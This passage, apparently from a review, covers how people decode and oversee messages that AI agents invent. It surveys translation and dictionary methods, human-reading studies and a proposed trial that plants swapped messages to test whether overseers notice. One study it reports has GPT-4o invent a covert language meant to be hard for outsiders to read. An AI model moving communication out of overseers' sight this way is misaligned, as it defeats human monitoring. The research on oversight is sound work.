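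The system starts from a language model trained on English and continues training on the agents' messages, so that it represents both in the same space. It then trains on two tasks. In denoising, it restores sentences in which some words are missing or out of order. In back-translation, it translates a message into English and learns to recover the original message from the translation, and does the same starting from English. If the two languages have similar patterns, these tasks can place messages and captions with similar roles close together in that space.

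The researchers varied how the distractors resembled the target. They scored each translation against each of the photograph's five captions using BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 100, and kept the highest score.

| Distractors | Share of vocabulary used | Message entropy (bits) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same category, such as other giraffes | 56% | 6.8 | 7.41 |
| Same broad group, such as other animals | 73% | 9.3 | 6.08 |
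| Any photographs | 68% | 7.8 | 6.85 |
| One from each of nine other categories | 66% | 7.7 | 9.21 |
| None (messages from untrained agents) | 100% | 14.3 | 0.071 |

The best translations came from the game in which every distractor belonged to a different category. Levy and colleagues suggest that this game encourages agents to convey what kind of thing is in the picture, which captions also tend to mention. The agents with the most varied messages had the worst translations. Protocols in which each position or token corresponded more clearly to a single attribute also tended to translate less well, although such structure is supposed to help a reader. The researchers translated only three protocols per game, so these patterns are tentative.

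The translations usually captured the main theme but often missed details. Among the examples that Levy and colleagues selected from the 1,000 best-scoring translations, a woman with a tennis racket became a man, a black shirt became blue, and a truck became a bus. On another measure, which compares a text directly with the photograph, the translations from the best game scored 0.19, compared with 0.29 for real captions and 0.15 for messages from untrained agents.

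The system didn't do well on the same photographs when the two protocols came from the same game but different random starting points. Levy and colleagues conclude that each training run produces its own protocol. An observer would then need a new translation for every run, even when the task, vocabulary and agent design stay the same.

### When the translator adds something

One of the translations ended with "and a mouse", although the photograph showed no mouse. Levy and colleagues think the system may add such details because it has learned how long captions usually are. When trained to translate Chinese captions into English, the same system translated a caption about two zebras walking in grassland as one about a herd of elephants crossing a lush green field. The English was fluent, and a reader without the photograph would have had no reason to doubt it.

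The risk is especially high when messages carry little information. In the game with the best translations, message entropy was 7.7 bits, equivalent to about 210 equally common messages. The English captions averaged 10.5 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 28,000. A message can place a picture in one of a few hundred groups, but the system then has to write a complete caption. It can write a typical caption for the group. The laptop may then come from the message, while the system may add the mouse because laptops and mice often appear together.

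The comparison with untrained agents doesn't rule this out, because the system apparently failed to produce normal captions for them. By the researchers' measure of novelty, none of the word sequences in that output occurred in the English training text, compared with 30% to 43% for the trained agents. A system that ignored the messages and wrote fluent captions at random would probably have repeated some sequences from the training text, since many captions share phrases such as "a man on a".

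A better control would be to swap messages between photographs, run them through the finished translator, and score each translation against the captions of the wrong photograph. Any remaining BLEU score would come from what captions have in common, so only the difference between this score and the normal one would reflect what the messages contribute. To check a particular detail, the researcher could use pairs of photographs that are alike except that one contains a mouse. If the translator mentions a mouse equally often for both, the detail is invented.

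Levy and colleagues propose another check for future work, which is to translate a message into English and back, then see how well the receiver does with the result. This would show whether the English version has lost something the receiver needs. The check could still miss details the translator made up, because the translator learned both directions together. The translator might write "and a mouse" whenever a certain token appears and turn the phrase back into that token, although the token has nothing to do with mice. A person, or an image model that took no part in the training, should therefore also try to pick out the photograph from the English alone, once with the doubtful phrase and once without it.

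### Building a dictionary from messages and meanings

An observer who knows what each message was about can look for the parts that carry each meaning. Linguists call the smallest meaningful parts of a language morphemes. The English word "dogs", for example, has one morpheme for the animal and one for the plural. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2025) introduced CSAR (count, select, ablate, repeat), an algorithm that finds morphemes in agents' messages.

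1. The observer supplies a list of messages, each with a set of simple meanings, such as {red, circle}. The algorithm lists every unbroken string of tokens that occurs in the messages and every combination of meanings.
2. It counts how often each string occurs together with each combination, and computes their mutual information.
3. It selects the pair with the highest mutual information and adds it to the dictionary.
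4. It removes that string and meaning from the messages where they occur together, then returns to the second step. It stops when nothing is left to explain.

Suppose there are three records: "4" for a plain square, "4 9" for a square with a cross in it, and "6 9" for a circle with a cross in it. Token 9 and the cross are both present in two records and both absent from the other, so their mutual information is

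$$\tfrac{2}{3}\log_2\frac{2/3}{4/9} + \tfrac{1}{3}\log_2\frac{1/3}{1/9} \approx 0.92 \text{ bits}.$$

Other pairs tie with this one because the example is so small, and the algorithm has rules for breaking ties. If it selects token 9 and the cross, it removes both, leaving "4" paired with a square twice and "6" paired with a circle once. Removing each selected pair prevents the algorithm from matching the same part of a message twice.

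Boldt and Mortensen first tested CSAR on artificial languages whose morphemes they knew. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of proposed entries that are correct with the share of correct entries found. CSAR scored 0.79 for exact matches, while two older methods for aligning words between languages scored about 0.38. CSAR did worse when there were few messages, when multi-token forms overlapped, and when the language wasn't compositional.

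They also ran it on English captions, using the objects in each photograph as the meanings. It correctly paired "cat" with cats, and both "bicycle" and "bike" with bicycles. But its 100 strongest pairings also included "snow" with skis, "street" with cars and "bathroom" with sinks. An English speaker can see that these words name the surroundings, but someone observing an emergent protocol could easily take its word for snow to mean skis.

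CSAR produced surprisingly long dictionaries for emergent protocols. The five protocols below each had a vocabulary of 32 tokens and messages of up to 8 or 10 tokens. The second column gives the number of simple meanings in the game, which is the number of entries an ideal compositional dictionary would need.

| Game | Simple meanings | Dictionary entries | Average tokens per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
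| Four attributes with four values each | 16 | 223 | 3.1 |
| Eight properties, each present or absent | 8 | 156 | 2.1 |
| One picture of a coloured shape | 11 | 1,124 | 1.8 |
| A set of pictures with something in common | 14 | 396 | 1.5 |
| The same, but the receiver sees other examples | 14 | 351 | 1.9 |

The first game has only 256 possible objects, so a dictionary of 223 entries is almost as long as a list with one message per object. Many entries are rare, and the algorithm assigns less confidence to those it finds last. But the five dictionaries are each still equivalent to between about 58 and 112 equally common entries when weighted by how often their entries occur. So a vocabulary of 32 tokens doesn't guarantee a dictionary of about 32 entries.

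The entries also overlap. In the game with single pictures, each meaning had, on average, the equivalent of about eight equally common forms. Token 29 was listed for ellipses, rectangles and triangles, and also for grey, green, white and yellow. In the last game, token 32 went with circles, rectangles, triangles and ellipses. It may have marked that the message was about a shape, or stood for something that wasn't among the meanings supplied.

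Nobody knows the true morphemes of these protocols, so Boldt and Mortensen couldn't check the dictionaries directly. An older program, Morfessor, divides words into parts without using their meanings. It found 94 parts in the first protocol, less than half of CSAR's count, and 2,898 in the third, more than twice CSAR's count. CSAR has the advantage of using the meanings, but it relies only on records of what the sender emitted, so an observer would still have to test its entries on a receiver.

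### Looking for fixed positions

The algorithm in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* looks for positions in a message that always contain the same token when a picture has a certain property.

1. It groups the messages by the value of a property, for instance whether the first shape in the picture is filled.
2. Within each group, it finds the positions where every message has the same token.
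3. If several positions vary together, it records their tokens as a combination.
4. It discards any position that has the same token in every group, since that token can't distinguish one value from another.

In one test, the pictures showed two shapes in one of four spatial arrangements. For one set of senders, seven of the ten positions never changed, which left three to decode. ASRD found six rules for these positions. Particular patterns corresponded to two empty circles, two filled squares, and two filled shapes of different kinds. ASRD could find the rule for filled shapes of different kinds because the researchers had added "both shapes filled" to the list of properties. If they had listed only the individual shapes, they might have concluded that the message conveyed nothing definite about the shapes.

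ASRD found no rule for the spatial arrangement. The messages may not have conveyed it, and the receivers paired with these senders found the right picture only 23.5% of the time. But ASRD could also have missed a partial link, because it requires a token to be the same in every message of a group, after it removes messages that the sender rarely uses for that kind of picture. A token that appeared with the same arrangement nine times out of ten could be quite informative and still not produce a rule. CSAR uses mutual information, which would detect such a link.

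On cropped photographs of people, animals and round objects, receivers succeeded about 95% of the time, and ASRD found between 12 and 25 rules per sender. The researchers had sorted the photographs' 96 attributes into 18 types. For one sender, each rule needed every position that varied and identified only one value of one attribute, such as skateboarding as the activity. The rules probably explain only a small part of the receivers' success. The researchers acknowledge that the method may work less well when a message doesn't divide into meaningful parts, and that suitable properties are harder to choose for complex pictures.

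### Matching tokens with concepts

Concept best matching, which Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir introduced in 2024, matches each token to one human concept. The observer counts how often each token occurs with each concept, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. Suppose that token A occurs 40 times with dogs and 35 times with grass, while token B occurs 30 times with dogs and 5 times with grass. If each token were labeled separately, both would be labeled "dog". In a one-to-one pairing, A as "dog" and B as "grass" gives a total of 45, while A as "grass" and B as "dog" gives 65, so the method chooses the second pairing.

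The result is a short dictionary and a score for how much of the protocol it accounts for. The dictionary is sensible if the agents have one token for each concept. But if tokens A and B both mean "dog" and the dogs described by A happen to stand on grass, the dictionary is wrong about A. The CSAR results suggest that such synonyms are common. Levy and colleagues also point out that the method maps individual tokens rather than whole messages, so it can't represent a meaning that depends on a combination of tokens.

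In a separate experiment, Levy and colleagues labelled whole messages with the concept that occurred most often in each message's photographs, using only photographs with a single labelled concept. With 12 categories, the labels had an F1 score of 0.64. For 67% of the messages, more than half of the photographs belonged to the same broad group, such as animals, but for only 23% did more than nine tenths belong to one group. These labels would often give an observer the right general idea, but relying on any single label would be unsafe.

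### The claims for AI Mother Tongue

In *AI Mother Tongue*, Liu (2025) gives two agents a shared codebook, learned by vector quantization, and argues that the codes form an interpretable language. The agents see a picture of a handwritten digit and exchange short sequences of codes while playing a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or defect. Liu's tools record how often agents use each code, map which codes are similar, and measure how codes correlate with cooperation and defection. Liu takes these correlations as confirmation that the codes carry the agents' intentions.

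The designer fixed the correlation between codes and actions in advance. The system counts a sequence as cooperation if its first code comes from the lower half of the codebook, and as defection otherwise. A dictionary that divides the codes into "cooperate" and "defect" is therefore certain to be right, but it only repeats the designer's rule and reveals nothing the agents invented.

The game also gave the agents little reason to communicate. They trained on their joint reward, which was 8 or 10 if both cooperated, 3 or 4 if only one did, and 0 if neither did. Cooperating was therefore the better choice whatever the other agent did and whatever the picture showed. After about 200 rounds, the agents settled on one code sequence for cooperation and used it almost all the time. Because the message hardly ever changed, it carried almost no information, and the agents would have done just as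 well without reading it. Liu instead describes this as convergence on an efficient shared meaning.

Liu also suggests subtler meanings for two sequences that both count as cooperation. One might mean pretending to defect before cooperating, and the other waiting before deciding to cooperate, but Liu doesn't test either reading. Sharing a codebook also doesn't ensure that agents understand the codes in the same way, since the agents with successful misunderstandings shared their tokens too. The tools make it easy to inspect the codes and see that the agents settled on one sequence. However, Liu reports no trial in which people used the dictionary to understand or predict anything beyond the designer's rule.

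### What each method needs

| Method | Kind of message | What the observer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Translation by belief (Andreas and colleagues) | Vectors or tokens | A sample of situations, a model of how the sender chooses messages, and human messages for the same game |
| Table of messages and actions (Mul and colleagues) | Few enough tokens to tabulate every message | The action that followed each message |
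| Probe (Wolff and colleagues) | Vectors or tokens | A guess about the content, and the correct answer for each example |
| Unsupervised translation (Levy and colleagues) | Sequences of tokens | English descriptions of similar scenes, with no need to pair them with messages |
| CSAR (Boldt and Mortensen) | Sequences of tokens | The simple meanings behind each message |
| ASRD | Sequences of tokens in which positions matter | The properties of each picture, including any useful combinations |
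| Concept best matching | Tokens | The concepts present in each input |

Discrete messages matter most to decoding methods that count tokens. CSAR, ASRD and concept best matching all need tokens that recur, so an observer would have to cluster continuous vectors before applying these methods.

Knowledge of the environment matters at least as much. The three counting methods can find only meanings that the observer has listed, and may give a token the wrong meaning if the right one is not on the list. Unsupervised translation needs no such list, but it can express only what people tend to write about similar scenes. Translation by belief comes closest to avoiding these limits because it compares whole situations, but its answer must still come from the available human phrases.

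These experiments give little direct evidence on whether a smaller vocabulary makes decoding easier. Levy and colleagues chose their vocabulary and message length in preliminary runs and then kept them fixed, Boldt and Mortensen used 32 tokens for every emergent protocol, and Mul and colleagues left studying the number of tokens for later work. The protocol with nine messages was the easiest to read, but its messages also had to stay closest to actions, so either property could explain the result. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to decode protocols from the same task and the same agents with several vocabulary sizes, and test each dictionary on messages not used to compile it.

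## Studies with human participants

People can send agents' tokens or read them. A teammate may need to do both, but an overseer mostly reads. Since 2021, researchers have tested people on both sending and reading, with vocabularies of 9 to 16 tokens. Others have tested how well people read agents' sketches or invented words.

### Choosing a message from a map

Li and colleagues let a person choose the messages for one of the four agents in their hunting game. Each message was a string of four binary digits, so there were 16 possible messages. The researchers recorded what trained agents saw and which message each one sent. They plotted these observations with t-SNE, a method that arranges complex data on a flat map so that similar items are close together, and labelled each point with its message. Observations in the same cluster tended to have the same label. During the game, a cross on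 the map marked the agent's current observation, and the person chose the message that seemed most likely given the labels of nearby points.

The team did slightly worse when a person chose the messages than when the agent chose its own, but better than with random messages. The averages cover 20 episodes with a person choosing and 200 for each of the other two conditions. Li and colleagues don't report how many people took part.

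The researchers take the result as a sign that people can interpret discrete messages. But a person or a simple program could do well by copying the label of the nearest points, without knowing what the messages mean. The map would also work with continuous messages, since the person could send the vector recorded at the nearest point. They tested people only with discrete messages, so the trial can't show whether discreteness helped.

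### Sending tokens and reading them

In *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022) tested the same people in both roles of a two-player game. A lost child on a 9-by-9 grid sends one token, and a parent who can see only nearby squares has up to 20 steps to find the child. Agents trained on the game had divided the grid into patches and used nine tokens to refer to them. Prototype tokens that were close together tended to refer to nearby patches, a similarity that one-hot tokens can't show.

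The researchers recruited 106 people online and kept the 76 who finished the session and passed an attention check. Each person used either prototype or one-hot tokens and played 20 rounds as the child and 20 as the parent, with an agent in the other role. Nobody told them what the tokens meant. They learned by watching a replay of the parent's path when they played the child, and by searching when they played the parent.

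Both groups saw numbered dots in the same arrangement on a flat map. In the prototype group, the arrangement reflected the tokens' learned positions, so a token's place on the map gave a clue to its meaning. In the one-hot group, the researchers removed that clue by shuffling the tokens among the dots, differently for each person.

| Person's role | Steps with prototype tokens | Steps with one-hot tokens | Significant difference? |
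|---|---|---|---|
| Both roles together | 12.74 | 13.64 | Yes (p = .017) |
| Child, who sends | 13.09 | 14.54 | Yes (p = .001) |
| Parent, who reads | about 12.4 | about 12.7 | No |

The parent's figures follow from the other two rows, assuming both roles count equally in the overall average. When people read tokens, as an overseer would, the helpful layout saved only about a third of a step.

Karten and colleagues suggest that people keep exploring after they receive an unhelpful token, while agents in the parent's role don't. If so, a person can misread a token and still find the child fairly quickly, so the number of steps is a poor measure of how well people read the tokens. Asking participants which part of the grid each token meant would have been more direct. The trial also had no group of parents without tokens, so it can't show how much either kind of token helped.

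Participants responded faster in later rounds, although the researchers saw no direct improvement in team performance. When people sent tokens, the speed-up was clearer with prototype tokens (a correlation of −0.24 between round number and response time) than with one-hot tokens (−0.08). Familiarity with the screen should have helped both groups, so the difference suggests the layout made tokens easier to choose.

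Karten and colleagues conclude that people can interpret prototype tokens. Their results much better support the narrower claim that a meaningful layout helps people send tokens. Both groups used discrete tokens, so the trial can't show whether discrete messages are easier to read than continuous ones. The researchers had trained agents with continuous vectors on similar tasks but didn't test people with those messages.

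In a second experiment, participants drove a car through a junction among agent-controlled cars. None of the drivers could see the other cars, so they depended on messages. An interface translated the agents' tokens into warning triangles that marked where other cars were likely to be. The agents sent messages at every step, at about half of the steps or at about 30% of them. The 126 people in the analysis got through without a collision in 74.6% of rounds with constant messages, 80.1% at the middle rate and 79.1% at the lowest rate. They responded fastest at the middle rate, averaging 0.98 seconds, compared with 1.12 with constant messages and 1.16 at the lowest rate.

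The interface had already translated the messages, so this experiment tested how often agents should send them, not whether people can read them. Too many messages can apparently make people perform worse even when they don't have to interpret any tokens. An overseer reading translated vectors might have the same problem.

### Reading a token without a label

Tucker and colleagues came closer to testing an overseer's task. Their agents played a referential game with pictures of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. The agents used ten prototype tokens, each with a position given by two numbers, so the researchers could plot them on a flat map. Participants saw eight tokens with English labels, such as "dog" or "truck", and one of the remaining two without a label. They also saw two photographs, one of each kind whose label was not shown, and chose the one the unlabelled token most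 likely referred to. Guessing would be right half the time.

The researchers collected 2,093 answers from 253 online workers. They tested five separately trained sets of agents and, as a baseline, a map that placed the ten names by their positions in a language model's representation of English.

| Source of the map | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 597 | 65.8% |
| Agents, run 1 | 294 | 49.3% |
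| Agents, run 2 | 301 | 76.1% |
| Agents, run 3 | 296 | 70.3% |
| Agents, run 4 | 300 | 79.0% |
| Agents, run 5 | 305 | 74.1% |

On average, people chose correctly 70% of the time with the agents' maps, with a standard error of five percentage points across the runs. This is well above chance, but not clearly better than the language model's 66%. The researchers report a p-value of .073 for the difference, which is probably too low because the test treats every answer as independent, although each worker gave about eight.

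The agents in run 1 had learned the game poorly, and their tokens for animals and vehicles were mixed together. Without that run, the average rises to 75% and the difference from the baseline becomes highly significant. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the results, but a designer could reject such a run in advance because of its low reward.

The task was easier than it may sound, because one missing kind was always an animal and the other a vehicle, so participants only had to see which group the unlabelled token was in. The researchers had also encouraged the agents to separate those two groups. The agents earned 0.75 for confusing two animals or two vehicles but nothing for confusing an animal with a vehicle, and noise on the channel made it risky to put tokens from different groups close together. The researchers also used labelled examples to give each kind of picture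 its own token, so only the tokens' positions emerged from the game. Protocols that agents develop without such help may have no reliable English labels to put on a map.

Tucker and colleagues believe they were the first to show people understanding new tokens. In an earlier test by Lazaridou and colleagues, people judged tokens that already had English labels, for instance by deciding whether "dolphin" could refer to a photograph of water.

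The participants in the new test relied on the token's position on a map. An unlabelled one-hot token would not have helped them. The test is therefore evidence that a meaningful layout helps readers. Such a layout doesn't require a discrete channel, because a continuous message could also appear as a dot on the same map.

### People's descriptions as messages

Tucker and colleagues compared prototype and continuous channels in an experiment where people wrote the messages and agents read them. Fifty-one online workers described pictures in their own words, producing 1,257 usable descriptions. A language model turned each description into a vector, which the researchers reduced to three numbers. The listening agent received these numbers and chose between two pictures.

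The researchers trained 120 teams for each type of channel, leaving one kind of animal and one kind of vehicle out of each team's training. Before the test, they used either 100 or 1,000 labelled examples to bring the agents' messages closer to English. The table shows the listener's success rate, which would be 50% by guessing.

| Channel in training | Labelled examples | Familiar kinds of picture | New kinds of picture |
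|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 100 | 73% | 53% |
| Prototype | 100 | 70% | 56% |
| Continuous | 1,000 | 72% | 52% |
| Prototype | 1,000 | 75% | 57% |

The continuous and prototype channels did about equally well. With 100 examples, continuous training was three points better than prototype training on familiar kinds and three points worse on new ones. With 1,000 examples, prototype training was slightly better on both. Neither was far above chance on new kinds.

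The results probably understate how useful the descriptions were, because the researchers had to use a description of a different picture of the same kind. A picture of a white dog, for example, might come with a description of a brown one. More importantly for the comparison, the listener received each description as an unrounded vector, whichever channel it had trained on, so the channel was in effect continuous for both groups during the test. An agent trained on one-hot tokens couldn't take part, because a new description doesn't correspond to any of its tokens.

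The experiment shows that training with a small set of prototype tokens needn't make an agent worse at understanding people. Nobody read the agent's messages, so the experiment can't show whether people would understand the agent better.

### Readable vectors and unreadable words

People can sometimes read continuous messages, which contain no tokens. In *Learning to Draw* (Mihai and Hare, 2021), agents played a referential game in which the sender described a photograph by drawing 20 straight black lines. Each line was defined by two coordinates at each end, so a message consisted of 80 real numbers. Six people then took the receiver's place. They saw 30 sketches from each version of the sender and chose among ten photographs each time, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

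When the agents had trained only to win the game, people found the right photograph 8.3% of the time, while the receiving agent always found it. The researchers added a "perceptual loss", a penalty that grows with the difference between a vision network's responses to the sketch and to the photograph. People's success rate rose to 38.3%, and the agent's fell only to 93.3%.

In *Shared Visual Representations of Drawing for Communication*, also from 2021, Mihai and Hare repeated the test with CLIP, a vision network trained on pictures paired with text. They also tried a different penalty, which compares the photograph with several randomly distorted copies of the sketch. The table combines results from the two papers.

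| Vision network | Training objective | Agent finds photograph | People find photograph | People find right kind of object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older network | Game only | 100% | 8.3% | 15.0% |
| Older network | Game and perceptual loss | 93.3% | 38.3% | 55.6% |
| CLIP | Game only | 93.3% | 5.6% | 15.6% |
| CLIP | Game and perceptual loss | 96.7% | 45.3% | 63.3% |
| CLIP | Game and distorted copies | 96.7% | 62.7% | 83.3% |

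The last column counts a choice as correct if the photograph shows the right kind of object, even if it isn't the target. Guessing would be correct about 19% of the time, with 10% from picking the target and 9% from picking another photograph of the same kind of object. The 15% and 15.6% in the table are therefore no better than guessing. Agents that trained only on the game had developed a visual code that told photographs apart without showing people what kind of object was in them.

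The test was a small pilot study. People also have a lifetime of experience with drawings, and they would hardly have done as well with the messages shown as lists of 80 numbers. Even so, people's success rose from 5.6% to 62.7% with the same vision network and the same kind of continuous message. The only change was that the training objective also rewarded sketches for resembling what they depicted.

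People can also fail to understand discrete messages made of letters they know. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o describe one of ten made-up flags in ordinary English, in an efficient language it invented, or in an invented language designed to be hard for outsiders to understand. Fifteen people and a second GPT-4o agent then tried to identify the flag without having been taught the invented languages.

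| Message | Length limit | People correct | GPT-4o correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 5 words | 85% | 97% |
| Efficient language | 1 word | 43% | 71% |
| Covert language | 5 words | 31% | 53% |

Some of the drop with the efficient language may be due to its shorter messages. But the covert language had the same length limit as English, and people succeeded 54 percentage points less often with it than with English. In one covert message, "Plo Rond Cen" stood for a light-blue flag with yellow ovals in the centre. Fragments such as "Rond" and "Cen" resemble real words, which may be why people still did better than the 10% expected from guessing.

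These trials used different tasks, so their percentages don't show whether people read sketches or invented words better. But within each type of channel, people's success varied widely with the sender's objective. A researcher comparing one discrete protocol with one continuous protocol could therefore get almost any result by choosing different objectives for the two.

### Languages that people help to shape

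People who take part while a language is developing can make it easier for themselves to use. In *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025), 45 participants first learned made-up words, such as "watopo" and "pikuku", for 15 of 27 possible pictures that varied in shape, colour and number. The words had no regular parts at the start. The participants then took turns as sender and receiver for four rounds, inventing new words if they wished. The receiver chose among four pictures, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

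Fifteen pairs consisted of two people. Another 15 people each worked with the language model Llama 3 70B, although the researchers told them their partner was human. Pairs of people succeeded 51.8% of the time in the first round and 79.8% in the last. Pairs of a person and the model reached 66.2%. Nine of the 15 people paired with the model believed they had been communicating with another person.

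Mixed pairs developed languages more like those of human pairs than those of two language models. Pairs of models more often used the same word for several pictures. This can work when the other choices make the meaning clear, but an observer who sees only the word would find it harder to understand. In all conditions, pairs whose languages had higher topographic similarity communicated more successfully. This fits the evidence that structured languages are easier for people to learn, though pairs who understood each other well may also have found it easier to develop structure.

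An overseer normally has to learn a finished protocol, and the early part of this experiment suggests how hard that can be. After studying the 15 original words twice, participants in the human pairs recognised them about 47% of the time but reproduced them exactly only 10.4% of the time. Fifteen arbitrary words were too many to memorise in part of a 70-minute session. An overseer could look words up in a dictionary instead, but might then miss a sudden change in meaning.

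### The missing comparison

No published trial appears to have compared how well people read discrete and continuous messages from the same game, so the premise in *On the Role of Emergent Communication for Social Learning* that people can't interpret continuous vectors remains an assumption. The sketching experiments suggest that this assumption is too general, but they had no discrete group and so don't show which type of channel is better for readers.

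A suitable trial could use a warehouse game with 64 situations, one for each combination of eight aisles and eight kinds of obstacle. The sender sees which aisle is blocked and by what, and the receiver must take the right equipment there. Each obstacle needs different equipment, so the agents lose reward if they use the same message for a fallen box and an injured worker. Participants only watch and read. They see camera pictures from half of the aisles, which they can compare with the messages.

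The trial would need at least six groups:

| Group | What the agents send | What participants see |
|---|---|---|
| Small vocabulary | Two one-hot tokens from a vocabulary of 16 | Two token numbers |
| Large vocabulary | One one-hot token from a vocabulary of 256 | One token number |
| Prototype | Two prototype tokens from a vocabulary of 16 | A dot on each of two maps |
| Continuous | Four real numbers with added noise | A dot on each of two maps |
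| Clustered | The same four noisy numbers | The nearest of 16 clusters on each map |
| No messages | Any of the above | Only the camera pictures |

The discrete channels all have a capacity of 8 bits. The continuous channel matches them if its signal-to-noise ratio is 15, which gives each of the four numbers 2 bits. The first two groups therefore differ in vocabulary size but not in capacity. Agents may use less than their full capacity, so the researchers should also choose trained teams that convey similar amounts of information and do equally well in the game. They should use the same training objective throughout and, as far as possible, the same training method.

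The group without messages shows how well people can guess from the cameras alone. Trials with agents that use ordinary language have included similar groups. *Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication* (2024) recruited 150 people and gave some of them a mute agent as a partner. *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) had separate groups in which only the agent, only the person, both or neither sent messages.

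For a fair comparison, all groups that see messages should have an equally good searchable log of past rounds, showing the situation, the message and the receiver's action. Participants could then find earlier uses of the same token or, in the continuous group, the most similar earlier messages. The log should leave out 16 of the 64 situations so the researchers can test whether people can work out messages for new combinations of aisle and obstacle.

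The main outcome should be comprehension, measured separately from the agents' success. *Successful Misunderstandings* points out that most studies of agents don't check whether the agents share an interpretation as long as they coordinate, and the parents in Karten and colleagues' game could succeed by exploring. Participants should therefore name the aisle and obstacle behind each message, then predict where the receiver will go and what it will take. In some rounds, the researchers should replace the message with one from another situation. The receiver will then act on the replacement, so participants can predict its action only by reading the message, not by relying on the camera.

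### Planting an anomaly

The trial should also test whether people notice when a message's meaning changes. In half of the sessions, software could swap the messages for two equally common obstacles, such as a fallen box and an injured worker, and swap them back before they reach the receiver. The robots would work normally and each message would be as frequent as before, so neither performance nor message counts would reveal the change. Participants could notice it only by understanding a message and seeing that it contradicts the camera picture. For vectors, the software can substitute a message recorded in the other situation.

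Other sessions should contain a change that shows up in simple counts, such as one message becoming five times as frequent. Comparing the two kinds of session would show whether a channel helps people interpret messages or only helps them inspect the log.

Participants who raise the alarm constantly will detect every change, so the score must also take false alarms into account. A standard measure is

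$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $H$ is the share of changed sessions in which a participant raises the alarm, $F$ is the share of unchanged sessions in which the participant does so, and $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Someone with 70% hits and 20% false alarms scores about 1.4. Someone who raises the alarm in 70% of sessions of both kinds scores 0. The researchers should also record how long people take to notice, because a warning may be useless after the receiver has acted.

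The trial would need many separately trained teams as well as many participants. Tucker and colleagues' four successful runs had a standard deviation of about 3.7 percentage points. With similar variation and about 300 answers per team, researchers would need roughly ten teams per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. If they included failures like run 1, the standard deviation would be about 12 points, and they would need nearly 90 teams per group. Before anyone reads the messages, they should therefore set the minimum reward for including a team.

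The clustered group's results matter most for what designers should do. If its members read messages as well as the small-vocabulary group does, designers could let agents exchange vectors and then cluster the vectors for the overseer. If they read worse, while the agents are equally successful in both groups, that would be direct evidence for making the channel itself discrete during training. If the prototype and continuous groups both do better than the small-vocabulary group, that would suggest that readers benefit more from seeing which messages are similar than from having a short list of tokens.

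## Training agents to use tokens with human meanings

A designer can change how agents learn so that their tokens come closer to human concepts, instead of decoding a finished protocol. Researchers have tried this with anywhere from no human data to a description of every situation the agents meet.

### The symbol grounding problem

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the underlying difficulty the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese dictionary would find each string of characters explained by more strings, and would never learn what any of them means. Harnad concluded that some symbols must get their meaning from something other than symbols. He proposed that elementary names attach to categories a system can pick out with its senses, and that other names build on these. Someone who has learned "horse" and "stripes"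 this way can then learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes".

Emergent tokens don't have quite this problem, because training ties them to pictures and actions. But an observer who has only a log of tokens is in the dictionary reader's position, and seeing the pictures as well may not be enough. Suppose 20 of 100 pictures show dogs, and the observer thinks a certain token means "dog". The token may cover only part of the concept. If the sender uses it only for the 8 dogs that are indoors, it always indicates a dog but misses the other 12. It may also mix several concepts, such as all 20 dogs and 20 sheep, so that the label "dog" is wrong half the time. Or it may track a feature that people have no word for, such as a left half that is darker than the right. If 30 pictures have that feature and 6 of them show dogs, the token carries no information about dogs, because 6 in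 30 is the same rate as 20 in 100.

The agents that succeeded on noise probably used features of this last kind. Human languages also differ in where they draw boundaries, and many have a single word for green and blue. When the boundaries of an agent's token don't match those of "dog", a better label can't make the token mean "dog", so training has to move the boundaries.

### Human-like categories without labels

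Human languages seem to balance two demands. Words should tell the listener a lot, but speakers can't keep track of too many distinctions. Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle*, built this balance into training. Their method, the vector-quantized variational information bottleneck (VQ-VIB), uses no human labels. The sender's network turns its input into a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, draws a point from the Gaussian distribution that they define, and sends the nearest entry in a learned codebook. The message is therefore a prototype token, although an input near the border between two tokens can produce either. Training maximizes

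$$\lambda_U\,U(X,Y) \;-\; \lambda_I\,\mathbb{E}\big[d(X,\hat X)\big] \;-\; \lambda_C\,I(X,C),$$

where $X$ is what the sender sees, $C$ is the message, $Y$ is the receiver's response and $\hat X$ is an attempt to reconstruct $X$ from the message. The designer chooses the three weights.

The first term is utility, the reward in the game. Training on it alone produces an ordinary emergent protocol. The second term rewards informativeness by penalizing $d$, the squared error of the reconstruction, so the sender is rewarded for conveying information the task doesn't require. For example, the warehouse robots' single token for both a fallen box and an injured worker would increase this error.

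The third term penalizes complexity, the number of bits that the message conveys about the input. As in the variational autoencoders of Resnick and colleagues, training penalizes an upper limit on this number, here the divergence between the sender's Gaussian and a standard one. For a single coordinate the penalty is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right).$$

This term is zero when $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ for every input, which makes the messages pure noise. At $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$ it is about 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits. Every sharp distinction the sender makes increases this term, so the sender keeps only those that improve the other two terms enough to outweigh the increase.

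Tucker and colleagues first tried this in a game where the sender sees which landmark is the target and the receiver has to go there. With every type of channel, including continuous vectors, a larger informativeness weight made agents learn faster, and a larger complexity weight made messages simpler and rewards lower. At the same complexity, VQ-VIB earned higher rewards than the other discrete methods.

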